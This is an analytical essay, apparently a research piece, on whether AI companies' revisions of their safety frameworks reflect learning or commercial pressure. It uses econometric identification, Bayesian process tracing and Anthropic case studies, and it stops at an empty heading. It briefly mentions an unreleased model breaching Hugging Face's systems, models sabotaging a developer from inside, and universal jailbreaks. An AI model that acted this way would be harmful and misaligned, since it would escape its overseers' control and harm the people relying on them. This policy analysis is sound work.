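# Telling learning from commercial pressure when AI developers revise their safety policies

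## Safety frameworks, their revisions and the two explanations

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on the catastrophic risks of its most capable models. The company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and sets out the protections it will have in place once a model acquires those abilities. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of these promises are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law.

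Developers often revise their frameworks, sometimes adding protections and sometimes weakening them. A weakening is any change that narrows, softens or removes a commitment, whatever the reason. The developer may say that it has learned something since it wrote the old clause, and a critic may answer that the clause had become expensive. It matters who is right, because developers should have room to improve a policy as they learn, but a policy that gives way whenever it costs money will fail when people need it.

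### What a framework contains

METR, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. The thresholds are based on threat models, which are detailed accounts of how someone could use a model to cause severe harm, or how the model could cause it on its own.

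Most of the safeguards are either security measures or deployment measures. Security measures protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without restrictions. Deployment measures limit what users can get the model to do once it is released. Nine of the frameworks also set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

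A threshold and its safeguard together make an if-then commitment that if a model has a certain capability, the company will already have a certain safeguard in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict form in which the developer picks one measurable proxy for the risk and another for how well its safeguards work. When the risk measure crosses its threshold, the safeguard measure must already meet its own threshold. If it cannot, the developer pauses until it can.

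Real clauses are looser. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which METR excerpts, commits the company not to deploy models that reach its "High" threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". For biology and chemistry, a model counts as High if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. So the company tests a new model against this definition and holds back the launch if the model qualifies and the safeguards are not ready.

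The level above High is "Critical", at which OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. A model would qualify if, for example, it let an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. Astra was the first model to be rated Critical, for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model, given suitable tools and access, could discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without human direction.

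Much depends on the words "sufficiently minimized", and OpenAI itself decides when the risks meet that description. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its score. The researchers also found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to steps as serious as pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its promise. Such wording also makes revisions harder to interpret, because a developer with a vague enough clause can change its conduct without revising the text.

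### The versions so far

All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, so a developer that changes a clause by the proper procedure has not broken its framework. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a formal role in the company's governance. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences.

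These are the main versions from five developers up to early December 2026:

- Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy: 1.0 on 19 September 2023, 2.0 on 15 October 2024, 2.1 on 31 March 2025, 2.2 on 14 May 2025, 3.0 on 24 February 2026, 3.1 on 2 April 2026, 3.2 on 29 April 2026, 3.3 on 26 May 2026 and 3.4 on 8 July 2026. Version 3.4 was still the newest on Anthropic's policy page (2026) after the company updated that page on 2 December.
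- OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: a beta version in December 2023, then version 2 on 15 April 2025, which the company introduced in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A rewrite was under way by 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but no version 3 had appeared by early December.
- Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework: 1.0 on 17 May 2024 and 2.0 on 4 February 2025, according to two entries in an online policy archive, AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* and AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Google DeepMind (2025) announced 3.0 on 22 September 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) followed on 17 April 2026.
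- Meta, Frontier AI Framework: public by December 2025, when METR included it in its comparison.
- xAI, Risk Management Framework: likewise public by December 2025.

### Learning and commercial pressure

Learning explains a revision if the change was caused by new information about risk, safeguards or how the policy works in practice. Commercial pressure explains it if the developer changed the policy because keeping the old commitment would have meant losing revenue, market position or investment. The developer's stakes are how much it would lose by keeping the commitment at a given moment.

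The reason for a revision does not determine whether it is a good one, because a company can draw a bad conclusion from good evidence or make a sensible change for money.

Two hypothetical questions separate the causes, at least in principle. Would the developer have changed the clause if keeping it had no commercial downside? Would it have changed the clause if it had learned nothing new? The answer to both can be yes, in which case either cause would have been enough alone. Both answers can also be no, which means the revision needed both causes. Suppose the staff find evidence that a threshold is a little too cautious. Nobody would reopen the policy over this in a quiet year, but the board makes it a priority when the threshold stands in the way of a launch six weeks away.

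Neither explanation requires bad faith. Researchers who argue for a looser clause may be sincere, and so may executives who worry about falling behind. Anthropic openly makes a version of the executives' case in its current policy, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, they "would lose their ability to do safety research". This claim is about both risk and market position, so even when it is sincerely held, it gives a company a safety reason to protect its business.

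### Four things a developer can learn

"We learned something" is too broad a claim to check, but it is easier to check when it is clear what the lesson was about. Anthropic's changelog gives the company's own reasons for most changes since 2023 and includes examples of different kinds of lessons.

A developer may learn that a capability is more or less dangerous than it had assumed. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In version 2.0 the company reduced the trigger to a checkpoint that prompts further testing and faster preparation, because it had come to believe that such abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not require the stronger safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research. New evidence about danger can therefore loosen one part of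 a policy and tighten another in the same revision. OpenAI also cites such evidence for its planned rewrite. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) points to early evidence about Astra's abilities and to an incident in which, as Axios reported, another unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems. The paper concludes from these that the company needs an approach extending beyond its current framework.

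Developers also learn what is feasible, since a promise may depend on a test or protection that nobody yet knows how to build. Anthropic once specified a sixfold safety buffer, in terms of scale, between its current models and a dangerous level of capability. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) reports discovering after a year that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. Version 2.0 of its policy calls for informal estimates instead. Questions of feasibility quickly become questions of cost. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of models in training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses, which is both information about the safeguard and part of the expense of keeping it.

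Developers also discover flaws in a policy's design when they try to follow it. Anthropic's first version required a comprehensive evaluation every three months. The company says this schedule pushed its teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness, and it reports finishing one round three days late. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. Other flaws come from ambiguous wording. Version 3.0 had a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean either the progress of AI systems or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1 and revised it again in version 3.4, saying the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Outsiders can check this kind of lesson most easily because the flaw is visible in the old text. Even so, the developer may have had other ways to fix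 it. A test schedule that rushes staff, for example, can be fixed with a longer interval or with more staff.

The last subject developers may learn about is what rivals and governments will do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises Anthropic's early policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens with a similar public commitment. Since version 3.0, the company has separated the measures it expects to take whatever others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on many developers, so the world could end up less safe if one paused while others continued without strong protections. Because Anthropic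 says this situation has not yet arisen, the lesson is a forecast and is harder to check than a test result. Governments can also prompt new documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, and left the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

Lessons about rivals are hard to distinguish from commercial pressure because one event can bring both at once. A competitor's launch can change a developer's estimate of what its own restraint would achieve for the world, and a revision that follows from the new estimate is learning. The same launch can also take away customers, and a revision meant to keep them is a response to pressure.

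### What an outsider can see

Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments appear to have weakened over time without clear justification. They write that when a company publishes no change log and no reasons, outside observers cannot easily tell "legitimate adaptation from weakening of commitments". They use "weakening" only for the suspect cases. If the word instead covers any loosening of a commitment, the difficulty is working out which weakenings are legitimate adaptations.

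A log that gives reasons for each revision helps outsiders check a developer's explanation. When Anthropic doubled the maximum interval between tests in its evaluation schedule, it gave hurried testing as the reason, and an outsider could ask staff or external reviewers whether that account is accurate. Without the logged reason, the outsider would see only that the interval had doubled.

Even so, the account comes from the company itself, which has something to lose. A company that wanted fewer interruptions to its launches could have made the same change and written the same entry. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said it had "learned a great deal" about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it. That may well be true, but it would not rule out commercial pressure. No entry in the changelog from version 1.0 to version 3.4 gives revenue or investment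 as a reason for a change. One would expect such a log from a company that acted only on evidence, but also from one that preferred not to mention money.

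## Why learning and pressure can predict the same change

When a developer trains a much more capable model, its staff learn things about risk and safeguards that they could not have known before. At the same time, the company has more to lose by holding the model back. If it then weakens a clause in its safety policy, either learning or commercial pressure could have caused the change. Many of the facts an outsider can collect, including a changelog that never mentions money, fit both explanations. A mathematical model with three equations makes the problem precise and shows what kind of evidence would solve it.

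### One event, two routes

An event such as a jump in capability, a rival's launch or a legal deadline can affect a developer's safety policy both through what the developer learns from it and through what the developer stands to lose.

- I = aE + u. Here I is how strongly the developer's new information favours weakening the clause. The number a is the amount of information that an event of a given size yields, and u is whatever the developer learns independently of the event, for example from an academic paper.
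- S = bE + v. Here S is the developer's stakes. The number b is how much an event raises them, and v covers changes in the stakes that have nothing to do with the event, such as a funding round that happens to fall in the same month.
- R = cI + dS + w. Here R is how far the developer weakens the clause, and a negative R means that it tightens the clause. The numbers c and d are how strongly the developer responds to information and to stakes. Everything else goes into w, including a new head of policy who likes short documents.

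Developers and their critics disagree about how much learning (c) and commercial pressure (d) contributed to a revision. If d is zero, the developer would have made the same revision even with nothing to lose commercially, and if c is zero, it would have made the same revision without learning anything.

Putting the first two equations into the third gives:

R = (ca + db)E + cu + dv + w

If u and v hardly vary, nearly all the information and nearly all the changes in stakes come from the same events. Then cu and dv are close to constant, and events are linked to revisions only through the sum ca + db. An analyst who compares the size of events with the size of revisions can estimate that sum, but she can't separate ca from db.

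For example, let a = 2 and b = 1, and suppose revisions grow one for one with events, so ac + bd = 1. A developer that responds only to information (c = 0.5, d = 0) would produce this pattern, as would one that responds only to money (c = 0, d = 1) or to both (c = 0.25, d = 0.5). For any number t, adding tb to c and subtracting ta from d leaves the sum unchanged, so infinitely many pairs of c and d fit the data equally well.

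If u and v are zero, I and S are the same series in different units, so even an insider with perfect records of both could not tell from the pattern of revisions which one mattered.

### Where the idea comes from

Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same observable facts. The term comes from economics. Sargent (1975) applied it to a dispute about what monetary policy can achieve, in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in June 1976.

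Sargent's companion essay, *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality*, makes the argument with two models of economic output. In one, output depends on the past money supply, and in the other, it depends only on the part of the money supply that people failed to predict. As long as the central bank follows one fixed rule, people's best predictions are a fixed function of past data, so an analyst can rewrite either model in the form of the other. Both then fit the data equally well, with the same errors. But if the first model holds whatever rule the bank follows, the bank can steady output by reacting to recent figures, whereas if the second does, no such rule works better than any other.

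Sargent concluded that only a change of policy regime could separate the two models, because the true one should stay the same when the regime changes. He and Salih Neftci looked for such a change in American data and found one in 1965. They could reject the hypothesis that the first equation had stayed the same across the break (p = 0.002), but could not quite reject it for the second (p = 0.062). Sargent called this evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular", but the method also applies to safety frameworks.

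Suppose the link between events and stakes changes from b₁ to b₂ while a, c and d stay the same. An analyst who compares events with revisions gets ca + db₁ before the change and ca + db₂ after it. Subtracting the second from the first removes the learning term and leaves d(b₁ − b₂). For example, if a = 1, b falls from 1 to 0.25 and the measured sum falls from 1 to 0.7, then d = 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4 and c = 0.6. So an outsider should look for periods in which a developer received the same kind of news but had less to lose. The dates of actual revisions may help identify some.

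This works only if nothing else changes at the same time. *Identifying the Monetary Transmission Mechanism using Structural Breaks* (Beyer and Farmer, 2003) shows that in a model of supply and demand, a known change in the supply equation lets an economist recover the demand equation, but not the supply equation itself. It also shows that in a model with three equations, a change in one is not enough to recover everything about the other two. A developer that starts selling a product has new stakes, but it probably also has new managers, who may respond to evidence differently. If c changes along with b, the subtraction gives the wrong answer.

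An analyst can also get separate estimates by adding an assumption, but then she has to defend it. Sargent describes a test that Robert Solow and James Tobin proposed for the effect of expected inflation on unemployment. Nobody could observe expectations directly, and the regression estimated only the product of their effect and the weights people placed on past inflation when forming them. Solow and Tobin separated the two by assuming that the weights added up to one. Sargent showed that if inflation followed a pattern that didn't fit this assumption, and people understood that pattern, the test would reject a true theory. Similarly, an analyst who assumes that companies always act for commercial reasons will conclude that every policy revision had a commercial motive.

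The economist Charles Manski's *Identification problems in the social sciences and everyday life* illustrates the problem with a person and an image in a mirror that move together. However often an observer watches, he cannot tell whether the image follows the person or the person follows the image unless he knows something about optics. Manski is mainly interested in groups whose members behave alike, either because they influence one another or because they face similar circumstances. If several AI developers loosen similar clauses within a few months, they may be copying each other, or each may be reacting separately to the same technical development.

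An earlier paper, Manski's *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), contains the formal result. It assumes that the researcher already knows which group each person belongs to and which personal characteristics directly affect behaviour. Even then, she cannot recover the group's influence if those characteristics are statistically independent of the ones that define the group, or if one set completely determines the other.

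Political scientists have the same difficulty with governments that adopt each other's policies. Gilardi (2010) names learning, competition and social emulation as the main reasons policies spread, and says the evidence usually cannot distinguish between them convincingly. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, compared governments that learn from one another with governments that learn only from their own experience. Governments of the second kind, acting independently, could have produced much of the accepted evidence that policies spread. But the two versions of the model make different predictions in some cases, and researchers can test those.

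### What partial overlap costs

Manski separates problems of identification, which would remain with unlimited data, from problems of statistical inference, which come from having too little data. If u and v were exactly zero, separating c from d would be a problem of identification. In practice they aren't zero, because developers sometimes learn things when little is at stake, and their stakes sometimes rise without any news about risk. An analyst could therefore separate c from d with enough revisions, and how many she needs depends on how strongly information and stakes overlap.

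Suppose she can measure both information and stakes, and their correlation is r. The variance of her estimates of c and d is then 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. Statisticians call this multiplier the variance inflation factor. At a correlation of 0.95, it is 1/(1 − 0.9025), or about 10.3. Dividing the number of revisions by this factor gives the number that would be equally informative if information and stakes were uncorrelated.

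In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions, giving nineteen revisions in all. The table shows how much evidence those nineteen revisions would provide at different correlations.

| Correlation between information and stakes | Variance of each estimate multiplied by | Nineteen revisions are worth |
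|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.4 |

The 0.95 correlation is illustrative. It would result if shared events accounted for 95% of the variation in information and 95% of the variation in stakes. If they accounted for half of each, the correlation would be 0.5 and the overlap would be a minor problem.

When information and stakes overlap, an analyst can estimate a developer's combined response to them, c + d, much more precisely than the difference between its two responses, c − d. If I, S and w are each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, then with nineteen revisions and a correlation of 0.95, the standard error is about 0.23 for c + d and 1.45 for c − d. If a developer responds mainly to information, with c = 0.8 and d = 0.2, the analyst would see clearly that it revises its policy after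 large events, but she could not distinguish the difference of 0.6 from noise. She would need more than 400 revisions for that difference to be two standard errors from zero, compared with about 22 if information and stakes were uncorrelated.

Counting clauses instead of versions would mostly repeat the same observations, because clauses that a developer rewrites in the same revision share the same event, the same news and much the same commercial situation. Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments, but they come from twelve of the nineteen revisions. Counting clauses separately does add information where some are more expensive to keep than others. The nineteen revisions are not a uniform sample either, since eight are Anthropic's and there is no reason why Anthropic and xAI should have the same c and d.

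Measurement error makes the problem worse and can bias the answer in one direction. Suppose only learning drives revisions, so that c = 1 and d = 0. The analyst measures stakes exactly, because launch dates and sales are public, but she has to estimate what the developer's tests showed, and the variance of her error is only a tenth of the true variance in information. If information and stakes have a correlation of 0.95, her regression would give information a coefficient of about 0.49 and stakes a coefficient of about 0.48, however many revisions she had. It would attribute nearly half the effect to stakes simply because she measured them better. An analyst with detailed test results and no access to the company's finances would make the opposite mistake.

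### Judging a single revision

Most arguments are about a single revision, where a regression is no use. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, explain how to weigh evidence about a single event using Bayes' rule. The researcher states the rival explanations and decides how probable each one is before seeing the evidence. For each clue, she then estimates how probable it would be if one explanation were true, and how probable if the other were. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

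Suppose a developer weakens a clause in the same month as a major launch. Learning could explain this timing as well as pressure could, since a new model also brings new test results. Say the probability of this timing is 0.4 if pressure caused the change and 0.3 if learning did. The likelihood ratio is then 4 to 3, so someone who began with even odds should now give pressure a probability of 57%.

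Now suppose that minutes of a board meeting leak, and they show a long discussion of the launch date and hardly a word about test results. If such minutes have a probability of 0.5 under pressure and 0.1 under learning, the ratio is 5 to 1, and even odds become an 83% probability of pressure. All four probabilities are invented. The minutes are only slightly more probable under pressure than the launch month was (0.5 against 0.4), but they are much stronger evidence because learning would so rarely produce them. A critic who says "this is just what a company under pressure would do" has considered only how probable the evidence is under pressure, and the calculation also requires how probable it is under learning.

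Fairfield and Charman recommend expressing likelihood ratios in decibels, a logarithmic scale, so that the weights of separate clues can be added. The launch month then has a weight of about 1.2 decibels and the leaked minutes about 7. They cite the statistician I. J. Good, who thought one decibel was about the smallest change in belief that people can reliably judge. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, or odds of 1,000 to 1, as decisive, which is far more than even the minutes provide.

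Weak clues add up if each adds something new. Six clues with a ratio of 4 to 3 would then count for slightly more than the minutes, but clues often overlap. Fairfield and Charman stress that a researcher must judge each clue in light of the ones she has already used. If a company gives a reason for a revision in its changelog, the company's blog post and chief executive will probably repeat it, whether the cause was learning or pressure, so treating all three as separate evidence would count one statement three times.

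They also advise researchers to treat a self-interested witness's evidence as "this source said this", and to ask how likely the source would be to say it under each explanation. A developer that had learned something would probably say so, perhaps with probability 0.9. A developer under pressure would have good reason to say the same, perhaps with probability 0.7. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the statement raises the probability of learning to 56%. It would be wrong to ignore this evidence, but it is about as weak as the launch month.

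People's conclusions also depend on their starting estimates. After the leaked minutes, someone who began 80% confident that pressure explained the change would be 95% confident, and someone who began at 20% would be at 56%. If they knew only about the launch month, they would be at 84% and 25%, almost where they started. Fairfield and Charman suggest that researchers can publish their likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own starting odds. They admit that the numbers are partly arbitrary in this kind of research. Publishing them lets two people who disagree find out which probability they disagree about.

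Evidence that looks damning can turn out to be weak, as a close parallel in politics shows. Stokes (2001), in *Explaining Policy Switches*, studied Latin American politicians who campaigned on one economic programme and carried out another. They may have switched because they thought the new programme was better for voters or because they wanted something from it for themselves. In passages that Equality by Lot's *Stokes, Dromi and democracy* (2014) reprints, Stokes notes that both kinds of politician would hide their plans in order to win, so proof that a politician did so does not show which motive they had. One of the Argentine officials who gave her the public-spirited explanation had lost his ministry amid accusations of corruption over privatisations. Stokes argues that even this does not prove that hope of private gain led to the policy, since corrupt officials could probably have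 enriched themselves under a different one.

If a developer weakens a clause in its safety policy and then earns more, the added revenue is little evidence of a commercial motive, though critics may take it as proof. A developer that loosened the clause on good evidence would also be able to sell more, so the revenue is about equally likely under either explanation (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

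A revision may have both causes. Fairfield and Charman use Stokes' case to show how to handle this. They replace two explanations with five, ranging from mostly one motive, through roughly equal shares, to mostly the other. It is hard to define "mostly" precisely enough that the five do not overlap. The linear model offers a definition when both causes favour weakening the policy, because cI/(cI + dS) is the share of their combined effect that comes from learning. This definition fails if the causes interact. If the board takes up a minor piece of evidence only because a launch is at stake, removing either cause would prevent the whole revision, so the revision cannot be divided into shares.

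### When the two explanations disagree

So far the news has always favoured weakening the clause. If the developer instead learns that a danger is greater than it thought, I becomes negative and learning predicts a tighter clause. Pressure still predicts a weaker one, because it comes from the cost of keeping the promise. In this case, the direction of the change is evidence about its cause.

When an event gives new evidence of danger, a is negative and b is still positive. Let a = −1, b = 1, c = 0.6 and d = 0.4. The sum ca + db is −0.2, so the developer tightens the clause a little. Without pressure, it would have tightened the clause three times as much. So a tightening shows that the developer learned something, if no other cause explains it, but it does not show that pressure was absent. If the developer weakens the clause, new evidence of danger cannot be the reason. Either pressure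 outweighed that evidence or the developer was acting on some other lesson.

Learning and commercial pressure therefore predict the same change only when the learning favours a weaker policy. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy added a threshold for AI research, which would be an odd way to save money. It also loosened the treatment of autonomous replication, which either explanation fits. Most changes on record are weakenings. Of the 306 changes that Zhu traced, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the binding text.

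OpenAI's planned rewrite will be a useful test because the company has pointed to evidence that its models' cyber abilities pose a greater danger. That evidence alone is a reason to expect stricter rules for such models. If OpenAI relaxes the rules, it will need to name a different lesson, such as a better safeguard or a new view of what its rivals' models can do, and outsiders can then ask for evidence of that.

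This reasoning works for only one lesson at a time. The same test results might convince a developer both that a model is more dangerous, which favours a tighter clause, and that defenders urgently need access to it, which favours a looser one. An observer therefore cannot tell from the direction of the final change whether pressure influenced it.

### Whether the causes are really distinct

Some would object that the model separates learning from commercial pressure when the two cannot be separated even in principle. A developer learns something both from the price of a safeguard and from the launch of a rival's AI model, and part of what it learns is that its promise costs more to keep than it thought.

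Learning and pressure differ in why new information led to a change, so the objection is right that new information cannot itself separate them. If the company would keep the clause once a donor offered to cover everything it would lose by doing so, the cost caused the change, even if the company learned about the cost only last week. In the model, news about costs belongs in S. If the company would change the clause despite the offer, because the safeguard does not work or no staff exist who could run it, it was responding to something other than money.

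The same thought experiment separates the two effects of a rival's launch. If the donor replaced the revenue from every lost sale, the developer might still drop its promise to pause, reasoning that an equally dangerous model is already available and its own pause would protect nobody. That would be learning. If it instead kept the promise because doing so no longer cost it money, it had been responding to pressure. Outsiders cannot run this experiment, so the two causes are hard to tell apart even though they are distinct.

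The donor does not resolve the harder case of a company that believes, as Anthropic does, that careful developers must keep up with the field to do safety research. For such a company, money alone would not make up for falling behind, and a threat to its business is itself evidence that keeping the promise would be bad for safety.

The model can represent this with one more term. Let I = aE + kS + u, where k is how much higher stakes strengthen the developer's safety case for weakening the clause. Putting this into the equation for revisions gives:

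R = caE + (d + ck)S + cu + w

Even if an analyst finds a period in which stakes rose and fell independently of events, she can measure only the sum d + ck, where d is concern for the business itself and ck is concern for the business as a means to safety. The ck term also covers the possibility that people with more to lose read their test results more favourably. She cannot tell a sincere strategic argument from a convenient one by looking at when a developer gave way.

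It can still show what matters most to people who rely on the promise, which is whether the developer will weaken its commitments as they become more expensive. If d + ck is large, the developer will do so, whether for the sake of its revenue or its influence on safety.

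## How new capabilities bring both evidence and revenue

A promise about dangerous models has little effect on a developer while its models are too weak to trigger it. When a stronger model approaches the threshold, staff have to apply the promise for the first time, and they discover which words are vague and which safeguards are hard to build. The stronger model is usually also the company's next product, so the promise may now be a binding clause, meaning that the company would have to delay or change the launch to keep it. The company therefore studies the promise most closely when keeping it would hurt the business most.

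### Testing and selling the same model

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, shows why testing and launches coincide. Staff had to assess a model comprehensively once it was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive such an assessment. That could mean a performance gain equivalent to four times the training compute, or six months of smaller improvements. Customers pay for the same improvements. If the company could not show that the model was well below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. It then needed stricter safeguards or temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If its security fell short, it had to pause training of equally capable models.

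Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was below a threshold and also decided whether to deploy it. If the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of one of them and try to clarify the text in the next update. A question about wording before a launch could therefore go to one of the people deciding on it, and the answer could later become an amendment.

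Even a cautious decision can serve both safety and sales. In May 2025, Anthropic said that the closer a model gets to a capability threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has passed it. The company wrote that adopting stricter safeguards early "simplifies model releases" and lets it learn from using those safeguards.

### The insider exemption of May 2025

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 it deployed all its models under ASL-2, which protects against opportunistic thieves and includes training models to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds defences against more sophisticated attackers and people who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

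Version 2.1 of the policy, dated 31 March 2025, committed Anthropic to ASL-3 controls against most theft by insiders, excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, Anthropic rewrote the footnote that contained this exclusion. The new version required protection against "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from employees with no access to systems that process model weights. Employees who had standing access to those systems, or could request temporary access, now counted as sophisticated insiders, and ASL-3 controls no longer had to stop them.

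Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes biological tests that included measuring how much the model helped people plan to acquire a weapon, having experts try to get dangerous help from it, and giving it virology tasks. After these tests, the company could not rule out that the model could give the kind of help ASL-3 is meant to guard against. Perrigo (2025) reported in *TIME* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the model had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models.

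Anthropic called its protections for Opus 4 a precaution because it had not established that the model needed them. They included classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for weapons content, and more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to authorise access to the model's weights, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such large files unnoticed. Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before first applying it to a model.

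Anthropic described the change as a "minor revision" on its policy updates page and gave two reasons in the changelog. First, the biological threat that triggers ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights would add little to that risk. Second, the other ASL-3 threshold covered models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic was mainly worried that such a model would sabotage the company from inside, which does not require stealing the weights.

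The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected the day after the launch that the change might not be small. Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes weights, or how many employees could access one. If many technical staff could, he argued, the exemption would also weaken protection against outside criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. He thought a thief might want the model for some unrelated purpose and then spread it widely. A stolen model able to do research, he added, could also help less careful developers catch up. He worried most that Anthropic had changed the standard because its security was not ready to meet the old one. He acknowledged that the company might have complied throughout, for instance through temporary measures too expensive to keep. He had some sympathy for Anthropic's biological argument and thought other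 companies' security commitments were worse.

We should expect a change shortly before the launch whether the cause was learning or commercial pressure. If Anthropic had reconsidered its policy on insiders for reasons unconnected with Opus 4, the date would be a surprising coincidence. A revision on a random day in the 330 days between versions 2.1 and 3.0 would have had about a 2% chance of falling in the eight days before the launch. But preparing for the launch could easily have led to learning, because staff working on the safeguards would have had to go through the ASL-3 standard line by line.

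The two explanations imply different events inside the company. If staff learned that insider theft mattered less than they had thought, the company should have an analysis that reached this conclusion regardless of whether its controls met the old standard. If staff were responding to commercial pressure, we would expect a security review that found the old standard unmet, followed by a search for a way to keep the launch date. Neither kind of document is public.

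The stated reasons are some evidence of pressure. They include no new test, incident or measurement, so Anthropic could apparently have made the same argument in March, when it last revised the policy and kept most insiders in scope. But people sometimes notice what a sentence implies only when they have to act on it.

The definition of a sophisticated insider is consistent with both learning and commercial pressure. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan to replace persistent high-level access to model weights with temporary access. The exemption covers people who can request temporary access. Staff who built this system may have realised it could not fully stop its own authorised users and judged this acceptable at ASL-3, or they may have needed a standard the system could meet. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it would keep improving its defences against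 more sophisticated insiders, which suggests it still valued the protection but did not think the launch should wait for it. The launch probably explains why Anthropic made the change in May, but it is much less clear that Anthropic would have kept the old standard without the launch.

### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic had also committed, in its 2023 policy, to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". On the day of the launch, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, reported that the company had not publicly done so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original commitment had also covered "warning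 sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model is approaching the next level, and that these were missing.

Each side was right about part of the promise. In version 2.2, Anthropic had defined a threshold for models that substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons. It expected such models to need ASL-4 safeguards, but left the details to a future update. Anthropic also said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 with Opus 4, so it must have had some way to assess this. But it had not published the warning-sign tests in advance, so outsiders could not hold it to them.

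Anthropic had dropped the promise 52 days before the launch, in version 2.1. According to the changelog, thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so the promise would have added unnecessary complexity. The company instead committed to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards.

The policy's text supports this reason, because it called for different combinations of safeguards against different dangers. A model that could replace an entry-level AI researcher required ASL-3 security and a written case about the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals, whereas Anthropic expected the state-weapons threshold to require ASL-4 for both security and deployment. But this does not explain why Anthropic dropped its promise of warning-sign tests, since it could have promised them for each threshold instead of each level. A change meant to improve the policy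 would have kept that promise. Anthropic removed it before anyone could ask for the tests, which fits a change made for convenience, although preparing them might have taken only staff time.

The timing of this revision is weak evidence of motive. A promise that falls due when a model reaches a certain capability will usually fall due near a launch, and a developer that finds the promise badly designed will have to change it before then.

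### When tests rule out neither high nor low risk

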